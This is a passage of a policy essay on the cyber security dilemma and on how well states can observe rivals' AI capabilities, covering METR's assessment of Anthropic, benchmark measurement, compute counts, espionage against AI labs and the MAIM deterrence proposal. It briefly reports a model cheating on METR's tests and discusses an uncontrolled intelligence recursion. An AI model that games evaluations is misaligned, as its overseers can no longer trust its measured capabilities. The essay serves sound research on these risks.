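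This is only partly reassuring. A victim can learn that it is weaker than it thought and decide to arm, as in Jervis's spiral. It can also draw the wrong conclusion, since the intruder's access might be worse than it looks. Lindsay's argument is strongest when the discovery is accurate and the weaker side has something it can safely give up.

In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue that a government that wants to retaliate with a cyberattack may have nothing ready to use against its chosen target. Preparing an attack can take a long time. Sandworm worked for nineteen months before it first cut power in Ukraine. Even a finished weapon may fail or do little damage, and the attacker can lose a valuable source of intelligence by using it. Borghard and Lonergan also think a victim will rarely respond to a cyberattack with conventional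 weapons, because most cyberattacks do too little harm to justify it.

Erica Lonergan, the same scholar under a later name, adds in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy reduces the pressure on a government to respond at once. If the public doesn't know about an attack, or the culprit can plausibly deny it, leaders can more easily ignore it. Secrecy has the opposite effect in Buchanan's account, because it makes an intrusion harder to interpret.

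If states hold back because cyber tools are weak, better tools could lead them to stop holding back. Bahrami and colleagues argue that this is happening. They say that hackers have had little effect on the battlefield unless they were much stronger than their victims, as Russia was against Georgia in 2008. Ukraine recovered quickly from most of the attacks of 2022. Bahrami and colleagues blame human limits, such as how many targets a team can study at once, and expect AI to lift them, so that attacks could do damage faster than victims repair it. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security products, and their argument is more a forecast than a finding. Still, Borghard and Lonergan's explanation is vulnerable to it because it depends on a technical situation that may change. Lindsay's explanation is less vulnerable, because states that want to avoid war can choose not to use stronger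 weapons.

### How much a quiet record proves

Over two decades, none of 433 incidents led to an armed response. If incidents are independent and each has the same chance, *p*, of leading to one, the chance of seeing no armed response in 433 incidents is (1 − *p*)^433. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.7 per cent, so a much higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the record.

The record shows that cyberattacks do not commonly lead to war. But the dataset averages about 20 incidents a year, and if 0.7 per cent of incidents drew an armed response, there would be roughly a three-in-four chance of at least one such response in the next ten years. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, and the record does not contain enough evidence to determine which.

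The 433 incidents are even less informative about crises, because most were espionage and most took place when nobody expected a war. If only ten had occurred in an acute crisis (an invented number), and each had a 26 per cent chance of provoking an armed response, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, makes the same point. Rivals can be in dispute for decades, whereas a crisis is a particular condition they may enter suddenly. We therefore can't infer anything about hacking during a crisis from a finding that hacking between rivals does not go along with escalation. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* therefore disputes the common assumption that reversible cyberattacks offer governments a safe way out of a crisis.

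If Lindsay is right that leaders choose hacking when they already want to avoid war, then war will rarely follow hacking even if hacking does nothing to prevent it. When Trump chose a cyberattack on Iran in June 2019, for example, he had just rejected airstrikes because he feared where they would lead, and Iran's leaders apparently did not want a war either. The cyberattack might have caused the calm that followed, or both governments might have decided to stop regardless of it.

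A lack of wars is also weak evidence against the rest of Buchanan's argument. Two states can break into each other's networks out of fear, feel less safe and spend heavily on more intrusions without going to war. The naval race between Britain and Germany was an expensive spiral for years before 1914. Researchers who count incidents can see what governments did about an intrusion, but not how frightened they were. Some officials called Moonlight Maze a war, but their alarm doesn't appear in these counts because it led to no retaliation.

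### Defend forward

The United States changed its policy in 2018, partly because restraint did not seem to be reducing attacks on it. Under Obama, a secret directive of October 2012 had required officials from several agencies to vet offensive cyber operations and weigh their risks. In August 2018, Trump gave the military more freedom to act on its own. Cyber Command had already published a new approach, now known as persistent engagement, in which its hackers confront adversaries continuously instead of waiting to punish a serious attack. "Defending forward" means doing this outside American networks, as close as possible to where an attack starts.

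The approach makes Buchanan's defensive intrusion a routine part of American policy. Its supporters think it will calm the rivalry, partly because hackers who keep losing servers and tools must spend more time on defence and have less for attacks. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two of its main theorists, also expect repeated contact to serve as bargaining without words, in which each side learns what the other will tolerate and both have an interest in staying below the level of armed conflict.

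Healey and Jervis explain that a relationship is stable if a move in one direction produces pressure back towards the starting point. Persistent engagement would therefore steady the rivalry if Russian or Chinese hackers responded to American pressure by doing less, but would make it worse if they saw the pressure as a challenge and did more.

The first well-known operation showed little sign of the calming effect. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the internet access of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread propaganda through fake online accounts. The Washington Post found no evidence that this had dissuaded Moscow from later cyberattacks. But the operation may have achieved its immediate purpose of keeping the company quiet during the vote.

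In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been placing potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, as a warning and to prepare for a possible conflict. Trump called the report untrue. The Kremlin's spokesman said that, if it was accurate, it pointed to a hypothetical possibility of cyberwar. No public retaliation followed. Russia had already been in American power companies' networks for years, so each government could describe its own access as a response to the other's. This is what Buchanan would expect, except that both governments reacted calmly.

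Valeriano and Jensen oppose the new approach. They say the earlier record was peaceful because the United States mostly waited in its adversaries' networks, gathered intelligence and struck back at particular threats. They argue that striking first could break the unwritten rules that had kept responses small. They also doubt that striking first would work, since only 11 of the 272 operations they studied were followed by even a temporary concession, and in all 11 cases the attacker had also used other means, such as sanctions or military threats. Trump seems to have shared some of their worry. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, he told an adviser in 2017 that "you and your cyber" would get him into a war.

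So far the evidence does not strongly favour either side. The escalation that critics feared has not become visible, but Volt Typhoon kept breaking into American infrastructure for years after the policy changed, which counts against the expectation that China would back off. The incident dataset is of little help. Its latest version has more than twice as many incidents at severity level four as the previous one, but it covers four more years and the team also searched more thoroughly. Governments have not waited for clearer evidence. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* quotes a recent American call to "seize and hold the initiative" and describes a similar shift in Britain's defence review of June 2025.

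### When a crisis has already begun

In his reply to Lindsay, Buchanan accepts that states have shown restraint but calls the evidence "mixed". He points to the alarm over Moonlight Maze and Solar Sunrise. Restraint also depends on who is in charge. He most fears a misjudgement during an existing crisis, when leaders are less patient.

Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examine such a crisis in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), using the United States and China as their example. Because a cyberattack takes so much preparation, each side would probably have hackers in the other's networks before the crisis began, and would want more access once it started. If one side discovered these intruders during a standoff over Taiwan, say, it could mistake spying or contingency planning for the start of an attack, even if the intruders had been there for years.

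Healey and Jervis reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In calm times, they argue, hacking relieves tension because it lets leaders respond to a provocation without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, it creates more chances for provocation and error, and each side's moves can prompt more from the other until leaders have few choices left. The widespread belief that attackers have the advantage adds to the danger when war already seems likely. This explains why the peacetime record looks so good and why it may be a poor guide to the next crisis. Schneider's games are the best evidence against this view, because the players held back even in a crisis.

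A mistake would do the most harm if it involved nuclear forces, a case James Acton considers in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*. During a crisis, a state has a good defensive reason to watch a nuclear-armed rival's missiles, because it wants to know whether they are about to be launched. Hacking may be the best way to do this, since a satellite in low orbit cannot watch one place continuously. But knowing where mobile missiles are would also help the state destroy them. A government that found the intruder would have to consider that someone might be preparing to disarm it.

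Acton identifies three ways a nuclear state could wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. It could mistake spying for sabotage. Malware meant for conventional forces could accidentally spread to systems that control nuclear forces. Or the state could blame its opponent for a third country's intrusion. In each case the intruder may think it has done something fairly harmless.

The risk is greater when the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning sensors detect nuclear missiles, but they also supply data to missile defences. If American officials thought that hackers were interfering with those sensors during a conventional war with Russia, they might conclude that Moscow was weakening the defences before a nuclear strike. American policy explicitly allows a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

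A government could even raise a false alarm without finding an intruder. It would probably notice bombs falling on its missile bases, but a good cyberattack might stay hidden until the government tried to launch its missiles. A state that believes its rival's hackers are very skilled could therefore suspect an attack when nothing seems wrong, or blame hackers when old equipment breaks down. It might also take dangerous precautions in peacetime. For fear of hacking, it could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, or it could let junior officers launch without orders if communications failed.

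Scholars who otherwise doubt that hacking causes escalation take threats to nuclear command systems seriously. Lonergan treats these threats as a narrow exception to her argument. Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that adversaries have reasons to enter the systems in peacetime, to gather intelligence, and in war, to disable the weapons. It is uncertain how exposed the systems are. Acton cites three Russian experts who think Russia's systems are too isolated to hack, and another who says cyber weapons are probably the most dangerous new threat to them.

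The fighting of the past few years has increasingly entangled nuclear and conventional forces. In June 2025, Ukraine's Spider Web operation used drones to attack Russian air bases that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, also points to the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. It thinks further entanglement is inevitable as conflicts increasingly extend into space and computer networks.

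Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players through a simulated crisis between nuclear states. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some knew that their own system might be vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, but they became more inclined to delegate or automate the decision to launch. Teams with an exploit were more worrying, because confidence in it encouraged them to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

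## How much of a rival's AI capability can be seen

For about thirty years, states have been unable to count their rivals' hacking capabilities, and several writers expect AI to be just as hard to judge from outside. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, argued that a new military technology leaves states unsure how a rival will use it and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the great powers knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody was sure how an army would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other would build more powerful missiles.

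Meserole thought AI raised both doubts. Armies build it into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems, so a rival has no single weapon to look for. AI's power depends on algorithms, data and computing power, which had improved steadily enough for short-term forecasts but not for long-term ones. Some of his reasons are dated, since he expected a lot from quantum computers and wrote four years before ChatGPT, but both doubts remain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still describes AI as a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles".

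Meserole also thought a government could learn a good deal about a rival from the AI on the market, since companies develop most AI and sell it. Hacking lacks this source of information. He objected to an all-out contest in which the United States and China stop trading AI hardware and software, partly because each would know less about the other, even though it would also depend less on it. He preferred export controls on selected hardware, fairly free trade in applications, and official channels for sharing information about the restricted technologies.

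However, the market only shows what companies choose to sell. In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep their most capable future models for internal use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. If the companies did this, rivals would lose much of the information Meserole valued, even without new trade restrictions.

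### Warheads, exploits and models

The table compares AI with nuclear weapons and cyber capabilities on six points that affect what a rival can learn.

| | Nuclear weapons | Cyber capabilities | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical footprint** | Large for silos, submarines and bombers; small for warheads | Almost none | Large for training; almost none for finished weights |
| **Secrecy** | Designs secret, numbers often declared | Nearly everything secret | Many models on sale; newest models and methods secret |
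| **What disclosure destroys** | Little | Often the capability itself | Part of the lead, if it reveals the method |
| **Rate of decay** | Decades | Weeks to years for an exploit | The model keeps working, but a lead can shrink within months |
| **Ease of measurement** | Fairly easy to count, harder to judge for quality | Very hard from outside | Easy to test if public, hard to interpret |
| **Time from decision to use** | Minutes for a missile on alert | Months or years without existing access | Months to train, little time to start running, longer for an army to adopt |

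AI capability is harder to see than a missile silo, which is large and stays in one place, but easier to see than an exploit, which is only code. Training a frontier model takes buildings full of chips, but the finished weights are a file that somebody could copy and carry away.

Washington and Moscow used to tell each other how many warheads they had deployed but kept the designs secret. AI companies similarly advertise what a model can do but hide how they trained it. Governments are more secretive about how they use AI. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, note that states have strategic reasons to conceal the AI they use in diplomacy and intelligence, and that their suppliers have commercial reasons to say little. They conclude that "the most consequential deployments are the least visible". Testing a model would not reveal much about how a government uses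 it, because the same model can serve many purposes.

Inspectors can count warheads without making them less destructive, but a software maker that learns of a zero-day can repair the flaw. An AI company that discloses its methods keeps its model but may lose some of its lead. Anthropic let METR study its internal research in 2026 but blacked out much of the resulting report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also admitted that the details were commercially sensitive.

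The three also lose value at different speeds. Warheads last for decades, while many exploits last only a few years. A model does not wear out, and nobody can disable it by patching their own software, but it loses its advantage when competitors catch up.

Outsiders can examine AI much more closely than nuclear or cyber weapons. A foreign government can buy access to a rival's public model and test it for months, which it could never do with a warhead or an unused exploit. It still has to interpret the test results.

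Rivals also get uneven warning of AI capabilities. A missile on alert can be launched within minutes, while the hacking group Sandworm needed nineteen months to cut off electricity in Ukraine. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Once a model is trained, its owner can run it on any available computers. A rival might therefore see a data centre being built but get no warning when the model inside it is finished.

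Armies take time to make use of a new AI model. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with American security officials and other experts, quotes Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary. He said that a model's military effect depends mostly on how well an organisation absorbs it, and compared an unprepared army to a dinner guest whose "jaw is wired shut". If he is right, a rival could learn more about an army's AI capability from its exercises than from its latest model.

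### Models that outsiders cannot use

A company's best model is often one that outsiders cannot try. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates reportedly told Axios that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that one such OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of mathematical results, which the company made public in October 2026. It also says that a mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem.

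Mathematical proofs are unusually good evidence of a model's capability because other mathematicians can check them without access to the model. But they show only what the company chose to publish, and a model that is excellent at mathematics may be ordinary at planning a military campaign. A cancelled release reveals even less. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Its rivals learned that a newer model existed but could not test it.

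METR's study of Anthropic is probably the closest look an outside group has had at how fast a frontier AI project is moving. Four researchers worked on it for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers reviewed results for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

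METR wanted to know how fast Anthropic's models were improving compared with their earlier pace. It concluded that on well-defined tasks they were improving about twice as fast, mostly because Anthropic's researchers were using AI in their own work. But the estimate varied a great deal with the data and the method:

- METR's overall judgement was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.
- Anthropic's own index of test scores gave 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
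- Anthropic had published 1.7 not long before, without its newest unreleased models.
- Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.
- Different ways of analysing the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR estimated that a year of work would plausibly bring between about sixteen months and three years of progress at the old pace. Employees estimated that the newest internal model had multiplied their own productivity by about twelve. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered this very weak evidence, because the answers came from quick, informal polls and a company does not speed up as much as an individual employee does.

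The unreleased models mattered to the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump and otherwise no change of pace. He adds that METR's team had not expected so much acceleration. If specialists who follow these companies were surprised, a foreign government relying on public information could be too.

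Readers of the published report cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

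Even with private data, METR could not settle every question. Anthropic has set thresholds meant to give early warning that AI is starting to speed up the company's research dangerously. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

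A foreign intelligence agency would rarely get eleven weeks of interviews and internal records with the owner's consent. METR was measuring a rate of progress, which is harder to determine than whether a model can do a particular task, so its wide range does not mean that nothing can be known about a rival's AI. But a government would need remarkable sources to know a rival's pace of progress much more precisely than METR knew Anthropic's.

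### Scores that depend on the method

Test results can mislead even when the model is public. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the second harness let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one deletes it so that companies' models are compared on equal terms.

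In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI used the higher figure and claimed that the model "saturates" the test, meaning that the test can no longer measure improvement. A rival would want to know both figures, because the lower one is better for comparing Astra with other models and the higher one is closer to what OpenAI could do with it. An intelligence agency that tested a foreign model with poor software could seriously underestimate the model.

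METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, also depends on the tester's choices. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it sometimes cheated. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

Claude Opus 4.6 showed a different weakness in the method. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) points out that the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR could tell that the model was better than earlier ones but not by how much.

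Harder tasks made capabilities easier to measure, up to a point. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported new METR results that included much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warned that measurement was becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

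The same models did badly when nobody could check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A defence ministry would care about this difference because finding flaws in software resembles the tasks on which models are improving fastest, while judging what an adversary will do in a crisis resembles the ones they still do badly.

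OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded at 46 per cent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing.

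He is probably right that a time horizon measured on tidy test tasks does not carry over to office work. But outsiders know a company's internal figures only because the company published them, and they cannot repeat the measurements. Given these two kinds of evidence, a rival could plan against models that finish a week's work alone, or against models that fail at more than half of the tasks that take a morning.

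Capability also looks different when measured by cost. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than people do. It tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each one per cent gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons from zero to about $3,300 for six models. Two of the older models produced no real improvement, although they had looked much stronger on ordinary benchmarks. Newer models may do better.

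Even the order of the leading models depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on an index that Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles from many benchmarks. But Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable leads in software engineering, 167 to 164.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that AI capability has no scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. The size of a rise in a score may therefore be very different from the size of the advance behind it. Lewis accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models, but doubts that they can show how many times better one model is than another.

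Customers may need only a ranking of AI systems, but arms control has usually needed quantities. American and Japanese negotiators could argue over the ratio of their cruiser fleets because they could count cruisers, but nobody can say what it would mean for one country's AI to be 70 per cent as good as another's.

### What a chip count leaves out

Negotiators who want a countable measure are likely to turn to compute. Satellites can photograph large data centres and the power lines that supply them, and companies often announce how many chips they have bought. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States alone has more than five million AI chips. Outsiders can also test published models and notice when well-known researchers change employers, but neither is as easy to count.

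Hickey (2024) reaches a similar view in *The GPT Dilemma*, where he considers how well a rival could tell civilian AI from military AI. He finds ambiguity at every stage, from the inputs to the model's capabilities, the systems built around it and their deployment. For example, a model trained to help doctors diagnose illness could be adapted to sort battlefield casualties. He thinks compute is the most promising input to observe, but computers that model the climate can also run military simulations.

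Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Researchers call computing power adjusted for algorithmic efficiency "effective compute". Suppose two analysts agree on how many chips a rival has, and the number stays the same. If one thinks algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the other thinks six times, their estimates of the rival's effective compute will differ by a factor of two after one year.

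| Years from now | Effective compute at 3× a year | Effective compute at 6× a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 | 8 |

After three years their estimates differ by a factor of eight, even though neither is wrong about the chips. Effective compute is only an input, so they could also disagree about what a model trained with it could do.

How much this matters to two rivals depends on whether new ideas spread between them. If both learn the same techniques at about the same time, a state with five times as many chips keeps its fivefold advantage. If they keep their discoveries secret, and the smaller state's algorithms improve 6× a year while the larger state's improve 3×, the smaller state catches up in about 2.3 years. A chip count is therefore less reliable when governments and companies guard their methods than when researchers publish and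 change jobs freely. Anthropic's redactions suggest that such secrecy is becoming more common.

A country's AI capability also depends on how it uses its chips. Since late 2024, developers have been able to make models reason for longer before they answer, and Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks that are impossible with a little reasoning become possible with a lot. A rival that tests a public model on a modest budget may therefore underestimate what the model can do when its owner spends far more.

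Pruet and colleagues propose two measures for comparing countries. National Inference Compute would measure how much useful output of a given quality a country's models can produce in a given time. Compute Mobilization Latency would measure the time from a government's decision to use the country's computers for a national purpose until they are ready. Both would be better than a count of chips. A million chips serving commercial customers may be little help in a crisis if the government needs months to take them over.

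However, a rival could work out the first of these measures only if it already knew how good the country's models were, and could learn the second only from plans or exercises. OpenAI also needs enormous amounts of computing power and could benefit if governments treated computing power as a national resource. But Pruet and colleagues do give one reason not to rely on compute. They think a small data centre could produce an important discovery that an adversary would find "essentially impossible" to see from outside.

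Seeing a rival's chips but not its models is close to the partial knowledge that Buchanan considered most dangerous. A government that saw a rival building more data centres but could not tell what they had produced would have reason to assume the worst.

### Where the comparison with hacking fails

A company can use or announce an AI model without losing it, whereas a state that uses or reveals an exploit may lose it. OpenAI published Astra's scores and sold access to it without making it any less capable. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with software makers so that they could repair their products. Such repairs remove flaws the model has found, but not its ability to find more.

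Holmes advises revealing what a weapon can do and hiding how it works. This is difficult with hacking, but AI companies do it routinely. On 22 November 2026, for instance, OpenAI released figures on its progress in pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the industry could agree on "common limits", according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026).

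Disclosure can still hurt the owner, since a rival that learns something is possible may try harder to achieve it, and a detailed account of the training would help it do so. Even then, the owner loses only part of its lead. It is hard to imagine a countermeasure, short of sabotage, that would make a rival's model worse at mathematics or engineering.

An AI lead shrinks because others imitate the leader or steal from it. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best ones by about four months. If that held on METR's tests, where the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, an open model would handle tasks a little under half as long as the leader's. Outsiders can compare only models they can test. One of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July and was still unavailable in early November, so the real gap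 between open models and the most advanced ones may be several months wider.

Outsiders therefore have different reasons to be suspicious of silence about exploits and silence about AI models. Every capable state hides its exploits, so a lack of public evidence is little help in estimating how many it has. An AI company normally wants customers to know how good its products are, so a long silence might mean that it has fallen behind, or that it has decided its best model is too dangerous or too useful to sell. A secret government project has no customers to impress and could stay silent for the same reasons as a hacking unit.

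## Spying on AI projects and the fear of sabotage

A government that fears what a rival's unreleased models can do, and lacks the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR, has a defensive reason to break into the networks of the companies building those models. The NSA broke into Chinese hackers' computers for a similar reason, to learn what the hackers were planning.

### What an intruder could do inside an AI company

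A government that only wanted to watch would look for internal test results, records of how much compute each training run uses, and researchers' discussions of their work. Much of this is in email, chat and shared documents, which an intruder could read from an ordinary employee's account without accessing the computers that train the models.

Test scores depend heavily on how the model is tested, so a careful intelligence agency would want to try the model itself. For that it needs the weights or an account that can use them. With the weights, it could also run the model on its own computers and build on it. If the agency could also change files, it could damage saved copies of the model or add bad data to its training. A company that found an intruder with this much access would know what the intruder could have done, but not what it intended.

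Spying on an AI company also harms the victim in a way that spying on a power grid does not, because a spy who learns how a rival trained its best model can use the method at home. Arnold (2025) warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that it is hard to separate spying to follow a rival's progress from stealing secrets to get ahead. When a defence ministry learns that a rival's new training method works, its engineers also learn what to try next. The victim may therefore lose part of its lead even if the spy's purpose was entirely defensive.

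A stolen model may contain other secrets. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a model trained on many classified documents. Governments keep such documents in separate compartments so that no single thief can get them all, but copying the model would be similar to stealing everything in its training data.

The known cases look more like theft than monitoring. American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2025 they added charges of economic espionage, which apply when a thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The prosecutors described an attempt to help China build its own AI industry, not to find out whether Google's AI was dangerous.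 Because Ding worked at Google, he did not have to break into its systems.

The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The theft alone could not confirm this, since the discussions would have interested a foreign agency following OpenAI's progress as well as a competitor or a curious amateur.

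There is no well-documented case of a state entering an AI company's network only to observe it. Such a spy would do no visible damage, and a company that noticed might not disclose it, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that this hasn't happened. There is some evidence that governments have not monitored foreign AI companies well. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold quotes an assessment that American intelligence had done only initial research on the company and so gave no warning.

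### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for deterrence between AI powers, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), depends on such spying. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and named it after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

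Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might develop weapons that its rivals could not answer, perhaps including a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promise to behave well, so they would try to sabotage its AI project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states have this incentive whether or not anyone plans for it. They want governments to turn it into an orderly system of threats that deters every state from trying to gain superintelligence alone.

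States would begin by watching their rivals' chips, computing power and data centres, and the work of their leading AI scientists. Spies would provide much of this information, at least until the rivals agreed to inspections.

Rivals would resort to sabotage if a state made what the plan calls a bid for dominance. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) distinguishes this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. It could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would threaten the builder's allies as well as its enemies.

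The response would escalate in steps:

- covert sabotage, for instance by corrupting a training run
- open cyberattacks
- missile strikes or other physical attacks on data centres
- attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

On this ladder, spying on a developer's communications falls below the threshold of sabotage, while stealing its model weights falls above it. A comment under a critical essay, written as if by one of MAIM's authors, explains that theft might count as an attack on the project because it narrows the gap between the two states, which is also the purpose of sabotage.

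Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. A state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. To keep the threat stable under the plan, governments would tell each other what they would not tolerate, put data centres where an attack would not kill civilians, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible.

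MAIM makes the cybersecurity dilemma harder to escape. In Buchanan's account, the victim of a defensive intrusion may wrongly suspect that an attack is coming. Under MAIM, that suspicion is reasonable, because the intruder has announced that it will attack if it dislikes what it finds.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, but preparing the sabotage could take longer, as the Ukrainian power cuts suggest. A state that waited for a recursion to begin before breaking in could easily be too late, so it would have to gain access to its rival's AI companies long before they did anything wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states prepare, but to people inside an AI company, that preparation would look like the start of an attack.

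Lohn suggests that states might feel less pressure to secure access to rivals' networks in advance if AI lets hackers break in and cause damage quickly. He also notes that faster attacks leave the victim less time to notice the preparations. States might then break in ahead of time less often but fear a sudden attack more.

### Whether a rival could recognise the danger

Arnold accepts much of the case for MAIM but doubts that states can see enough to make it work. He cites DeepSeek as an example of progress that counting chips would miss. The company said R1 had cost far less than comparable American models, partly because of better algorithms.

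The United States also has at least a dozen groups building frontier models, some of them spread over several sites. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for China because Western companies have poor security and China's government can watch its own citizens closely for foreign spies. But many Chinese companies publish their models, which helps American analysts. Either government could also spread false information to make its programme look backward, since a state that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged.

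Mistakes in either direction could be serious. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, China buys advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington might mistake the purchase for a rush to superintelligence. American spies might also miss an important new design, leaving Washington to do nothing while China pulled ahead.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, David Abecassis finds a deeper problem with the trigger. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, so a state can approach a recursion without deciding to. Companies cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and later training or better software can improve a model after it has been tested. If the developers are unsure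 how close they are to a recursion, a foreign spy reading their messages will be unsure too.

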